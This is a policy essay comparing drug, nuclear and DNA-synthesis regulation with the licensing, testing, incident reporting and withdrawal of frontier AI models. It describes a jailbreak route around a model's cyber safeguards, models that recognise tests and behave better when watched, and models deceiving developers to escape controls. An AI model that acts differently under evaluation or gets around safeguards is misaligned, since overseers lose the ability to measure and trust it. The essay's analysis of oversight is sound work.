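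A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver injury by ten, because the table leaves out people who took the drug and stayed well. If 20,000 people took it, 20 reports would mean a rate of 1 in 1,000. If two million took it, the rate would be 1 in 100,000. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If a television programme prompted 8,000 more reports of headaches from the same drug, liver injuries would make up 20 of 10,000 reports and the ratio would fall to 2, although the danger to the liver had not changed. The European Medicines Agency warns that other drugs in the database can also mask a signal, and that the illness being treated may be the real cause of the reported harm.

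Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew, and another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. That left about 80 for closer study, or five or six per drug, which a small team of specialists could manage.

The FDA publishes safety signals every quarter. Its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that listing a drug means only that staff are evaluating a possible risk. The agency's new database also shows the public individual reports as they arrive. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* objects that users can easily mistake these counts for rates, because the site doesn't give the number of patients taking each drug, contains duplicates and doesn't calculate a reporting ratio. Press coverage also brings in more reports, which can make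 a scare appear to be confirmed. Outside researchers benefit from seeing the data early, but the FDA could have added a plain warning that the number of patients is missing.

### What surveillance has caught and missed

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies in which researchers looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. The figure was still 85% for specific serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition, usually caused by drugs, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Doctors had reported only 4% of 674 cases.

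These gaps matter less for a rare and striking harm than for a common one. If a drug causes 100 cases of an otherwise very rare disease and doctors report only 6%, six reports are enough to draw attention. Heart attacks are common among older people, so when 94% of cases among Vioxx users went unreported, analysts had little to distinguish the drug from others that older people take.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted 123 serious safety events affecting 71 of the products: 61 boxed warnings, 59 public safety alerts and three withdrawals. Half of the affected products had their first event within 4.2 years of approval. Events were about twice as frequent for products with accelerated approval and for those approved close to a review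 deadline, which supports the worry about hurried reviews. But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events, so a short review does not by itself indicate danger.

Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) give newer figures for cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* covers only cancer drugs that act on a particular molecule.

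| Drugs | What the researchers counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 222 new products, 2001–2010 (Downing and colleagues) | Boxed warnings, safety alerts, safety withdrawals | 32% |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 (Mooghali and colleagues) | The same, plus ordinary new warnings | 69% |
| 214 drugs for rare diseases, 1999–2018 (*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*) | Any safety change to the label | 69% |
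| 37 targeted cancer drugs (*New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*) | New boxed warnings | 38% |

The 69% for cancer drugs includes ordinary warnings, so it does not mean that harms have doubled since 2010. Without those warnings, at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had an event, though researchers had followed them for less time. Later warnings are also hard to interpret, because they show both that the trials missed something and that surveillance found it. Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to include safety analyses, and for 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required these analyses because it already suspected problems with those drugs. Still, the result suggests that some harms go undetected because safety analyses are not required.

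### Sale first, proof later

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, largely for AIDS drugs. A company shows that its drug changes a surrogate marker, such as tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood, in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to check that benefit. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) note in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* that companies sometimes miss the FDA's deadlines for these trials.

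In 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of them past the planned completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials. Of the 52 cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, the FDA had converted 33 to ordinary approval by April 2025. For 11 others, the first approved use had been revoked or voluntarily withdrawn, and eight still had accelerated approval. Mooghali and colleagues point out that even conversion does not always mean that patients live longer or better.

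Makena shows how long a drug can stay on sale after its confirmatory trial fails. The FDA approved it in February 2011 to prevent premature birth, because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks among women who took it. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that Makena neither reduced births before 35 weeks (11.0%, against 11.5% on a placebo) nor made the babies healthier. Most of the women were outside the United States, partly because few Americans wanted to risk getting a placebo when their own doctors could prescribe the drug. The manufacturer argued that the trial had therefore missed the American women at highest risk. The objection was reasonable, but the FDA found no benefit in higher-risk groups either.

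In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of Makena. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the FDA ended the approval in April 2023. The company could sell Makena throughout, so it had little reason to hurry.

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report progress every six months and can face penalties for neglecting the trial. Congress also replaced the formal hearing for withdrawing approval with a shorter procedure. The FDA first used it against the blood cancer drug Pepaxto and took about seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 months for Makena. Pepaxto was an easy first case, though, because its manufacturer had already stopped selling it in the United States. The reform does not shorten the trials. Patients will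 use the melanoma therapy Tudriqev for about four years before its confirmatory trial produces results.

### What surveillance needs

Surveillance works best when investigators can tell which product a patient took. In early 2008, American hospitals saw sudden severe reactions in patients on heparin, a blood thinner. Each vial was labeled with the manufacturer's name and a batch number, so investigators soon traced most of the cases to Baxter, and then to a contaminated ingredient from China.

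Records of who used a product also help. Phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient in cold remedies and diet pills sold without a prescription, raised the risk of stroke in young women. Doctors had published suspected cases since 1979, but insurers had no record of who had bought cold remedies. Researchers led from Yale University spent five years asking stroke patients and healthy people what they had taken, and in November 2000 the FDA asked companies to stop selling the ingredient.

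To link a harm to a drug, doctors have to recognise the harm as unusual. The limb defects that thalidomide caused in babies were otherwise so rare that a few doctors could connect them with the drug from their own patients. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, one of the most common causes of death, and a placebo-controlled trial was needed to show the increase.

The regulator or manufacturer must also be able to withdraw the product. Merck could end most use of Vioxx within weeks, because pharmacies returned their stock and few patients had more than a few months' supply at home.

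## What drug regulation implies for releasing and monitoring AI models

Drug regulators clear trials, approve sales, collect reports of harm and withdraw products. AI developers pass through similar stages, but at most of them nobody outside the company can refuse to let the developer proceed.

| Drug control | AI counterpart | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance for trials in people | Safety case before a large training run | Developers decide for themselves |
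| Approval before sale | Review before release | Voluntary in the United States; the EU requires tests but not approval |
| Reports of side effects | Incident reports | Compulsory for some serious incidents in the EU and California |
| Withdrawal | Switching off access | The EU has an explicit power; the United States has improvised with export controls |

### Permission to train

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and that can withstand challenge. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill people. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each platform and get the regulator to accept it.

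A safety case for a training run would have to show that the model can't leave its closed environment, or that monitors would notice an attempt in time for staff to stop it. The developer has to make this case before the model exists. Drug companies have the same difficulty before the first human trial, so they rely on animal tests. AI developers can test smaller models. When OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold in August 2026, it used smaller-scale training to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August. Tests on small models may mislead if a dangerous ability appears only at a larger scale, as tests on rats and mice did when the animals tolerated thalidomide.

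An outsider could easily check some of the evidence. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its strongest models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power the work uses. When a monitor raises a flag, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An inspector could read the log of flags and see whether staff paused the work when they should have.

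OpenAI currently both writes and judges the argument that its models are safe. The FDA lets a company begin first human trials 30 days after applying unless the agency objects. A similar rule would suit training runs quite well, since a month is a tolerable delay for a project that takes several. Carpenter and Ezell give another reason to consider review before training. A model that fails its safety tests could still be stolen and run, whereas few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials.

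### Who could refuse a release

Geoffrey Hinton has called for AI models to go through an approval process like the one for medicines. Demis Hassabis has proposed a lighter review by an industry-funded body, which would have up to 30 days to review a model. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release if a third-party assessment has found the model "to present unacceptable risks" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

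Hinton's proposal resembles the American drug law of 1962, under which a company must get FDA approval before selling a drug. Amodei's is closer to the 1938 law, under which a company could sell a drug unless the FDA objected. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower than the proposal in Amodei's essay because it sets a high threshold and requires a judge's order. OpenAI has also moved towards regulation. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do, though not automatic licensing.

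Reviewers with 30 days, rather than the FDA's 10 to 12 months, could check a developer's tests and repeat some of them, but they would struggle to detect problems that appear only after months of use. Industry funding can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* observes that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies whose fees support it. An AI body funded by only a handful of large companies would depend on each of them far more than the FDA depends on any one drug company.

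The White House has refused to create an "FDA for AI". On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but expressly rules out compulsory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in cyberattack to count as "covered". Developers can then offer the government access 30 days before release. Mondaq reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days, and suggests that taking part may become almost compulsory in practice because a company that declines risks national-security scrutiny.

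On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the president that cannot be enforced in court. It deals mainly with how the companies govern themselves. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

A veto would give a regulator more influence than any of this. Carpenter and Ezell write that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has to stay on good terms with the agency that will review its next one. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, and a slow review would cost them at least as much. The regulator's influence weakens once a product is on sale. A study they cite of drugs the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 promises to do follow-up studies. An AI developer's promise to study its model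 after release deserves similar caution.

### Duties already in law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It presumes that models above a compute threshold carry this risk. A more detailed, voluntary code of practice asks developers to use independent evaluators in most cases, and to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a major security breach within five and a death within ten. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

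California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year and issue a report with each new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer in order to escape controls, even if no one is harmed, when this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both the European and the Californian rules, covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight.

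New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the EU, California and New York, developers can still release a model without approval.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) gives the EU maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of that company's revenue.

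### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

American officials showed in June 2026 that they could take a model off the market without any of these laws. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same underlying model, to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that government, private and company testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

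Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower method, using prompts that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known.

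On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. These are the company's own tests, but they are easy to repeat, and they suggest that an attacker gained little from the technique. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners", as a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) calls them, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on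 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Commerce could use that power here. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied its order to nearly all foreigners. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the statute settles whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. Under the export rules, a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States by "releasing" it, but a Fable user receives an answer without seeing the weights.

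The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model using only its answers. But the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, although an engineer with enough time could reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, found the legal basis more plausible. Particular answers might count as technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon already controlled under the rules. That could justify blocking those answers but is a weak basis for blocking the whole model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

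Anthropic had less procedural protection in this episode than American drug law gives manufacturers. It got no hearing and, by its account, no specific details of the government's concern. Makena's maker kept selling the drug for 30 months while it contested withdrawal. That is too slow for a dangerous product, but drug law also has an emergency route. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately as an "imminent hazard", and the company then gets a rapid hearing. A secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could fatally acidify the blood. An AI law could also allow immediate suspension followed by a rapid hearing.

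Without such a law, it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate blacklisting. A critic in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the administration had chosen voluntary review ten days earlier and then used the "least answerable instrument it had". No public evidence shows that the shutdown prevented an attack, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that it hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans.

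### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit the most advanced AI. Their first reason is that a model can change after release, while a drug's molecule is the same in the pharmacy as it was in the trial. A developer can retrain the model, and customers can train it further or connect it to tools that give it new abilities. Evidence about one version may therefore be of little use in judging the next. Fable's safeguards changed within a month of its launch.

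Regulators already oversee products that change after approval. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and a 2022 law lets manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved along with the device. A drug company may strengthen a warning immediately and inform the FDA at the same time, but it must wait for permission before making a major manufacturing change. Similarly, an AI developer could be allowed to tighten a classifier immediately but required to wait for permission before loosening one. Changes are much harder to regulate when a model's weights are published, because strangers make them on their own computers.

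Deep uncertainty is a harder problem. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have good methods for estimating how often. Some of AI's possible harms have no known probability, and others have not occurred to anyone. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, mostly finds the ones they think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

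The strongest of the four objections is that approval based on statistics needs a large sample of comparable events, and testers can't estimate the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Drug reviewers have also encountered harms that nobody was looking for, including thalidomide's, and some questions about AI do have measurable answers. For example, Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily others could learn it. Testers can estimate all of these.

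Carpenter and Ezell's third concern is that harms from AI can spread. A medicine mainly harms the people who take it, whereas one user of a model can injure non-users in other countries. This supports stricter approval before release, but it also means that one country's approval process cannot fully protect its citizens. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. The history of medicines is mildly encouraging, because Europe long had looser drug approval than the United States and tightened its rules, rather than leading the United States to loosen its own. But drug companies had to satisfy the FDA to reach American customers, while a developer that gives its weights away can reach users anywhere without any country's permission.

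The last objection is that many organisations share responsibility for an AI product. One trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells it inside an application, often without knowing how the first tested it. This is not yet a serious obstacle to supervising the leading developers, because there are few of them and they use enough computing power to be easy to identify. Supervising everyone who adapts a model would take a very large number of officials. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

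Doctors, pharmacists and insurers also help drug regulators, because they can refuse to prescribe, supply or pay for a medicine they distrust. The AI Now Institute considers this second line of defence underdeveloped in AI. Cloud companies could provide some of it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, and Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards.

The AI Now Institute would use drug-style approval mainly for applications. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays has a stated purpose, so a regulator can judge whether it works and whether its benefits outweigh its mistakes. A general model has no single purpose, and nobody can list all its possible harms in advance. For such models, the institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation, where regulators monitor risks to the whole system. It also suggests requiring developers to document their training data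 so that regulators can assess the applications built on their models.

This division makes sense for most everyday harms, such as those from a faulty hiring tool. But it would miss attackers who use the general model directly, and accidents during training, when no application exists yet.

### What testing before release cannot show

The rule of three, which limits what a drug trial can exclude, applies to AI tests too. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Over a billion uses, that would mean

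1,000,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 300,000 failures

A service that answers 100 million requests a day would reach a billion in ten days.

| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate not excluded | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The gap between testing and use is smaller for medicines. A medicine that two million people take after a trial of 3,000 has about 670 users for each trial participant, while the AI model in the first row has 100,000 uses for each test. Developers can narrow the gap by choosing difficult tests. If their test questions are 100 times as likely to cause a failure as ordinary ones, 10,000 tests are equivalent to about a million ordinary ones, and the possible failures fall to 3,000. Nobody knows the real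 multiplier, and it will differ for each kind of failure.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, but Carpenter and Ezell cite the worry that training may teach advanced models to behave well when they are being tested. Anthropic has since added to the evidence for this, reporting in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model's behaviour got somewhat worse.

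Suppose a model fails in 1 in 1,000 real cases but always behaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 10,000 tests, only the 1,000 it mistakes for real use can reveal a failure. Testers would expect to see one failure, with a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model recognised no tests, they would expect ten failures and would almost certainly see at least one. If it recognised every test, it would pass them all, however many they ran. When a model can recognise tests, making them more realistic or monitoring the model in real work is more useful than running more of them.

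A model can cause harm before any review of its release, because staff use it first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company saw kinds of failure that its existing tests had not covered, and it paused access. It then built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and restored limited access. This was useful and much like a phase 1 trial. But a drug company needs approval from an independent ethics committee and the FDA's tacit consent for such a trial, while OpenAI chose the users, watched the results and decided alone when to resume.

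Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator could reasonably demand more evidence before a developer releases them than before it launches a hosted service. The regulator could, for instance, require some months of use on the developer's own servers first. The developer would lose little by waiting if the model proved safe, though rivals might publish their own models in the meantime.

### Monitoring and staged release

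Developers often answer these objections by saying that no test can replace experience, so they should release models in steps and learn from each step. OpenAI draws this lesson from its internal trial. The company has an interest in early release, but the arithmetic supports its argument for some kinds of harm.

Take an invented model that fails once in 100,000 uses. It has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. Suppose that monitors notice one failure in ten, and that the company needs a day to respond. If it gives the model to everyone at 100 million uses a day, there will be about 1,000 failures during that day. If it starts with 1% of users, there will be about ten failures a day. After three days and 30 failures, the chance that the monitors have noticed at least one is

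1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Releasing an AI model in stages exposes a small group of users first, as early trials do with drugs, and can reveal problems within days. It helps least when a single failure would be disastrous. It is also less useful when harm builds up slowly, as with the painkiller Vioxx, or when malicious users behave well until the model is available to everyone.

Incident reports could extend monitoring beyond one company. Carpenter and Ezell mention that an official advisory committee asked for an American system modelled on the FDA's database of side effects. The FDA receives reports without knowing how many people took the drug, but a company that hosts a model can count every request. It could therefore calculate a failure rate, which a regulator could compare across versions.

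Reports of harm from AI models would be harder to collect than reports of drug side effects. A heparin vial carries a batch number, but a fraudulent email does not show which model wrote it, and people who use an application may not know which model it runs on. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn that AI was involved. Most reports would have to come from developers, who have the records but also the most to lose by reporting harm. Doctors failed to report most side effects even though they had no product to protect. A regulator would therefore need to audit records as well as wait for reports, as the FDA does when it searches insurers' data through Sentinel.

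Carpenter and Ezell hope that regulators can learn as they go. American drug law, which at first gave officials no veto, took most of a century to reach its present form. Regulators could use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, to learn which tests predict trouble before they gain the power to refuse approval. But the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. Congress twice tightened drug law only after people had died or been injured. Regulators can learn some of the same lessons from escaped test agents and failed safeguards, with much less harm, provided that developers have to report them even when nobody is hurt.

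## What decided each choice of stage, and who gained power from it

Four things could explain each regime's choice of stage, though its supporters often describe the choice as obvious. The technology may have had a chokepoint there, a disaster may have forced a law through, powerful governments or companies may have accepted only that much control, or an institution that could do the job may already have existed. More than one explanation can be true of the same regime, so it helps to find cases where one of these factors changed and the others did not.

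### Nuclear material

The chokepoint explains why nuclear control concerns uranium and plutonium, but not the form that control took. The physics was the same in 1946, when American planners wanted an international body to own every dangerous plant, as in 1968, when the treaty let countries own the plants and admit inspectors.

Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, compares the plans of the 1940s with the system that followed. She finds that governments knew analysts had already rejected national ownership with inspection, and knew why, but thought an imperfect system was better than none. They gave up a stronger system to protect their sovereignty and their industries.

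In October 1967 EURATOM, the nuclear energy community of six West European countries, set conditions for its members to join the treaty. The IAEA was to check EURATOM's own controls instead of inspecting directly, and controls were to apply to nuclear material, not facilities. West Germany wanted as few inspections as possible, with instruments measuring the flow of material at certain "strategic points". The Soviet Union disliked this method, and nobody had yet shown that it worked. But Moscow wanted to restrain West Germany more than any other country, and the Soviet negotiators gave way once they believed West Germany would not join otherwise.

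The focus on material was partly a West German negotiating success, not just a consequence of physics. In Ozga's reading, this focus meant that the IAEA had no right to enter a facility unless nuclear material was present, and for the next 30 years its inspectors did not look for work on weapons.

American officials asked for much stronger inspection powers when their own security was at stake. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the United States proposed that both superpowers stop making bomb material. Its officials concluded that the IAEA needed stronger powers to verify this, and they wanted inspectors to have full access to plants and the right to search for secret ones. The treaty they later drafted, which mainly restricted other countries, gave inspectors neither power.

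Disasters explain these choices less well. Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the IAEA was created more than a decade after the bombings. Later shocks, such as India's nuclear test and the discoveries in Iraq, did lead to tighter rules. Ozga finds that some of these changes revived principles from the 1940s that governments had rejected for political reasons.

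What governments would accept therefore best explains how far nuclear control went. But better diplomacy probably could not have saved the 1946 plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge its failure "overdetermined", because the two sides distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from an agreement.

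### Laboratories and DNA

Governments chose to control laboratories even though living organisms offer no good chokepoint. The best explanation is that the NIH already paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. Fifty years later, the 2026 policy on dangerous virus research still relies on grants.

Disasters are a poor guide to when governments will act. The Select Agent Program grew out of the plague order and the anthrax letters, but the influenza of 1977, which may have been the worst laboratory accident in history, led to no new law, and the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk led to no inspectorate. Congress could regulate American laboratories by itself, whereas inspecting a foreign military plant required the consent of the government that owned it.

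DNA screening is the clearest test of what decides the choice of stage, because no known attack with synthetic DNA could explain the choice. George Church had pointed out by 2004 that DNA synthesis was a chokepoint where screening could work, but the US government took another 20 years to require it. Even then, the requirement covered only buyers with federal funding, because the grant system determined whom officials could compel.

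### Medicines

The sulfanilamide deaths affected both the timing of the 1938 Act and the stage it controlled. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the Act, calls the idea that new regulatory laws follow tragedies "a commonplace assertion among scholars". The idea is true but incomplete. By 1937 a bill to replace the old drug law had been in Congress for four years. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments but Congress had stalled. The deaths got the bill moving, and legislators rewrote its drug provisions in response.

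The 1962 law began with Senator Kefauver, whose main concern was prices and who wanted to make companies license their patents to competitors. In June 1962, Kennedy administration officials and the drug industry produced an alternative bill that did not mention patents. Kefauver protested, the administration withdrew its support, and the effort appeared to have failed. The thalidomide story broke in the American press a few weeks later. According to *Orphans in the Market*, the version that passed had lost most of the provisions meant to increase price competition.

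The thalidomide disaster revived a bill that other people had drafted for different reasons, but without the parts the industry most disliked. *New Rules for New Drugs* observes that the response "far exceeded the nightmare case that provoked it".

The FDA was also ready to use the opportunity. Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote with Ezell about licensing AI, published a long history of the agency, *Reputation and Power*, in 2010. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, credits him with carefully documenting how FDA officials exploited such openings to extend their influence. Some of this is what competent officials do when Congress finally pays attention, though a libertarian reviewer would be quick to see empire-building.

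Britain's slower response to thalidomide shows how much the existing agency mattered. The drug injured far more babies there than in the United States, and *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* notes that officials had already begun a quiet debate about drug safety. But the Medicines Act of 1968 took effect only in 1971. In the meantime, a voluntary committee checked new medicines, which reduced the urgency. The Act applied only to new drugs, and the review of thousands of older ones finished in 1990. In the United States, the FDA had been reviewing safety evidence since 1938, so Congress only had to make its approval compulsory.

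The four explanations mostly cover different questions. A chokepoint determines where control can work, and a disaster often determines when a law passes. The law can go only as far as powerful actors will accept, and existing institutions shape who carries it out. For AI, this makes the bills that Congress has not passed more important than they look, because after a serious accident legislators would probably turn to an existing draft. Companies have written some of those drafts.

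### Owner, inspector, gatekeeper and screener

Each regime also gives somebody a particular kind of authority.

| Authority | What it holds | What it can do alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner: the international authority proposed in 1946 | Mines, plants and material | Run a plant or shut it | Whoever controls the owner controls the technology |
| Inspector: the IAEA | Access and information | Report what it finds | Governments may not act |
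| Gatekeeper: the FDA | A veto over sales | Refuse a product | Established companies benefit, and politicians apply pressure |
| Screener: DNA suppliers, NIST and the FBI | A share of the task each | Refuse an order, fail a supplier or investigate a buyer | Nobody sees every order |

An authority that owns the plants has the most power, and it can shut one without proving anyone's intentions. That power also makes it the hardest kind of authority for rivals to accept. In 1946 the United States could count on a friendly majority in the United Nations, and the Soviet government expected an international authority to do what Washington wanted. A similar proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would develop the most capable models together. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a project could hold back economic growth if others can't build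 on its models.

States accept an inspector much more easily because it can do so little, but they still worry about what it might learn. EURATOM's members, for example, worried that inspectors from communist countries would spy on their industries.

The FDA's power comes partly from its veto and partly from its reputation. Carpenter said in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (Harvard Gazette, 2010) that Americans believe the agency has kept them safe. He called Frances Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide onto the market the most vivid event in building that reputation.

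A veto can also protect established companies. Proof of effectiveness requires expensive trials, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Kefauver had set out to make medicines cheaper, but his law gave their makers new protection from cheaper competitors. Until 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug first approved after 1962 generally had to supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, even though the original maker had already proved both.

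The same would be true of a licence for AI models. A safety review that cost $5 million would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run, but it would end most university projects. A licence that covers only the largest runs avoids most of this problem, because only large organisations can afford them.

DNA screening divides authority more than the other regimes do, so a supplier, NIST or the FBI could not easily use it to dominate biologists. But this division also means that no one is responsible for detecting when a buyer splits an order between suppliers.

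### What goes uncontrolled at the top

None of these authorities has much power over the strongest holder of the technology. In nuclear control this was deliberate. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) explains that in the 1940s and 1950s most proposals treated existing arsenals and the spread of weapons to new countries as closely related problems. Governments began to separate them in the 1960s.

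During the treaty talks, countries without nuclear weapons proposed that the nuclear powers stop making them, ban tests and reduce their stocks. The final text committed the nuclear powers only to "pursue negotiations in good faith". India's delegate objected that "the mere declaration of good intent does not provide any credible commitment". Britain and the United States offered to open their civil plants to inspectors, mainly because other countries complained that being inspected would put them at a commercial disadvantage. The offer excluded anything connected with national security. The Soviet Union refused to open even its civil plants.

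Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* describes the result of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a closed club that gave five arsenals legal recognition. After 1971 its members were also the five permanent members of the Security Council, which judges violations. V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in the Geneva talks, said in 1967 that his government could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not the same discrimination in peaceful development.

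Many weaker countries nevertheless wanted the treaty. Most had no prospect of building a bomb and did not want their larger neighbours to build one either. Fifty-five countries signed on the first day. Hunt also argues that the treaty helped to legitimise the use of force in the name of preventing proliferation, and he links it to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That war had many other causes, and the treaty does not authorise anyone to attack. But his worry is harder to dismiss after the bombing of Iran's declared enrichment plants.

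The United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals through separate treaties in which each inspected the other. The world's stock fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, nearly nine-tenths of them Russian or American. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. No international inspectorate has restrained the strongest states in this way, though a rival of equal strength sometimes has.

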